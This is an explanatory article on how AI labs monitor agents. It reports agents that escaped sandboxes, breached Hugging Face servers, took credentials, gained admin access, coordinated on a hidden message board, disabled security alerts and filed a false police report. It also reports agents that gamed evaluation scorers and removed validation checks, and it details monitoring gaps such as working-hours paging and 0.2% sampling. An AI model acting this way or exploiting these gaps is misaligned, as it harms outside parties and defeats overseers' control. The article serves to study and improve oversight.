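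For training runs and Codex, the reviewing model checks a session at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free room in its context. A turn can take hours, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

The agent keeps working in the meantime. If it makes a tool call every ten seconds, it can make 180 calls in half an hour, so this system can limit the damage from a harmful call but usually can't prevent the call itself. A gate such as Auto-review is meant to prevent harmful calls.

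OpenAI also has a version for outside customers, which monitors tool use by models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity. It doesn't cover every kind of request, and it may have less context where OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data. When it flags a case, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. A company like the shop could therefore get a warning based on reasoning it isn't allowed to read. OpenAI's staff don't routinely see the flagged cases.

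### The Hugging Face incident, replayed

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. Agents powered by an internal research model were taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym when they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some of its credentials. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR, which investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

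OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running on those evaluations. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped them in that time.

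This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself after it knew about the incident, and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident, so it would have been worrying if the monitors had missed it. A replay also can't show how many harmless evaluations the monitors would have flagged that week.

The incident may also have been unusually easy to detect because so many agents took part. A monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging any one attacker would flag at least one of 700 more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰), if the chances were independent. The same monitor would miss a lone attacker 99% of the time, so an incident with fewer agents would be a harder test. The number of agents can't fully explain the early warning, though, because fewer were probably involved in the first half hour.

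Alerts about evaluations now page people only in working hours, and the escape happened during an evaluation. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, about twice the 30-hour lead in the replay. The real attack ran from a Saturday to a Monday. Whether the replay's warning would have reached anyone in time therefore depends on the hour of the escape and on whether the alert paused the evaluation automatically. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

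### A real escape in September

A live training run in September 2026 provides stronger evidence. A model in an environment without internet access found a way out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this let the team investigate during the run.

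The Press Trust of India dated the escape to September 20, a Sunday, so the quick response fits the rule that staff can be paged about frontier training at any hour. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened containment, and resumed on October 1.

Unlike the replay, this detection didn't depend on anyone already knowing what to look for. But it is one success, and a monitor's misses are much harder to count, because an escape that no monitor flagged and that caused no visible damage might not appear in any report.

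In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

### Reading traces after an incident

Stored reasoning also helps investigators after an incident. They can start from a confirmed event, such as a connection in a server's log, find the session it came from and read what the agent wrote just before. They can then search other sessions for the same plan.

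METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, published work on the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. METR found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Reading them all at one minute each would take nearly 1,200 hours, so an investigation on this scale also needs software that can search and group text.

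The agents' messages and reasoning offer evidence of why they acted, which network logs can't settle. The agents accessed test solutions in Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, although the logs alone suggest an attempt to steal the answers. The motive affects what OpenAI should fix. Moving the answers somewhere safer would stop their theft, but it might do little about agents that attack other systems to learn how they are being graded.

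In Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments, what the models wrote about survival hardly affected what they did, so conclusions about motive need some caution. METR also had the messages between agents, which helps, although the same model wrote both the messages and the reasoning.

A smaller case from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* shows why an agent's motive matters when trying to prevent a repeat incident. An agent had switched off security alerts. OpenAI found that a user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent had taken this to include notifications from the monitoring system. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI needs to make the alerts independent of the agent's settings, and perhaps train its models to read instructions less broadly. If the agent had instead been sabotaging the monitoring deliberately, neither change would do much to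 stop it.

Investigators may also need records that seemed unimportant when the agents produced them. OpenAI's August report traces the message board to training runs that began in May and June, when models could reach an internal service for installing software packages. A company that kept reasoning only from flagged sessions would probably have lost much of this history. Monitors can't flag sessions they don't read, so records of unmonitored work should be kept longer than records of monitored work.

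### What happens to flagged training sessions

When a monitor flags a session during training, OpenAI keeps the session in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, even though this means successful cheating still earns a reward. Penalizing flagged sessions could teach the model to hide its cheating, as Baker and colleagues found. Dropping them would have a similar effect, because training would stop reinforcing cheating that the model describes openly but still reinforce cheating that it hides.

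OpenAI therefore has to remove the incentive to cheat in some other way, for example by closing the loophole in the task. Until it does, training keeps rewarding the cheat. The monitors also run separately from training, so training can continue during an investigation.

OpenAI counts misalignment flags during a training run and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. Choosing among runs this way still puts slight pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI could reduce the risk by checking that independent evidence, such as network logs, also shows less misconduct before it favours a run with few flags.

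### Anthropic's review after the fact

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a slower process, according to Diario TI, in which an automated system reads transcripts of the company's internal use after the work is finished. A separate monitor searches training data for cases where a model cheated to get a reward, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The report covers the period up to July 15.

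Anthropic says most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors can read it, but it gives no percentages. For some traffic, it reviews only a random 0.2% of sessions. This traffic included the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models got into real systems without authorisation. A sample that small will nearly always miss a single serious incident, though it can reveal behaviour that recurs in thousands of sessions.

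On July 18 a Claude model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic did not find out until September 28, 72 days later. It disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions such as submitting forms on real websites, and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Even reading every transcript the same evening would have been too late to stop the report to the police. Internet access was the cause Anthropic could remove, and removing it protects against incidents the monitors would miss. Reading transcripts still helps show which restrictions an agent needs.

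A person then has to check what the monitors find, and METR's October review of the risk report found that these checks ran days behind. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. If that is right, Anthropic can't assume that the risk would also be low for a more capable model with the same monitoring.

### Coverage, detection and response time

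Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats its agents as potentially disloyal employees. The plan proposes three measures: how much of the agents' work the monitors cover, how well they detect misconduct in that work, and how quickly someone responds. A company needs to do well on all three. For example, monitors that cover 90% of bad sessions and detect 80% of those will find 72% of bad sessions, but if someone takes a week to respond, the company will prevent very few of them.

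DeepMind has used a prototype to review about a million completed coding tasks, and built on that work to create a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, with no sign of hostile intent. An overeager agent can still delete the wrong files, so a company that wants to prevent damage should count these alerts as correct. A company looking for scheming models might count them as false alarms, so the two could report very different false alarm rates for the same monitor.

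False alarms are also why OpenAI doesn't page staff around the clock for everything it monitors. Restricting alerts to working hours reduces interruptions but leaves long gaps at night and on weekends. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause, so that a false alarm outside those hours would pause an agent's work instead of paging an engineer.

Monitoring coverage has improved since July, when the ExploitGym evaluations had no misalignment monitor. Outside reviewers found gaps in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's coverage, but METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system as it stood on July 21, before coverage expanded.

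Of all the measures, detection has the least public evidence. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, and audits current internal traffic, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates. In the post's comparison of models used as monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitor's prompt for Sol. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the model's effect from the prompt's, and OpenAI may need to rewrite the prompt whenever it changes the monitor model.

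OpenAI could better estimate what its monitors miss by running them on misconduct found by its auditor agents, which change tasks and environments to draw out such behavior. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and making up records to replace lost data. OpenAI knows about these cases independently of its monitors, so it can count how many the monitors miss. This test would overstate the monitors' real performance if the auditors mostly find conspicuous failures, but OpenAI could still publish the results by type of misconduct, alongside the false alarm rate on ordinary sessions.
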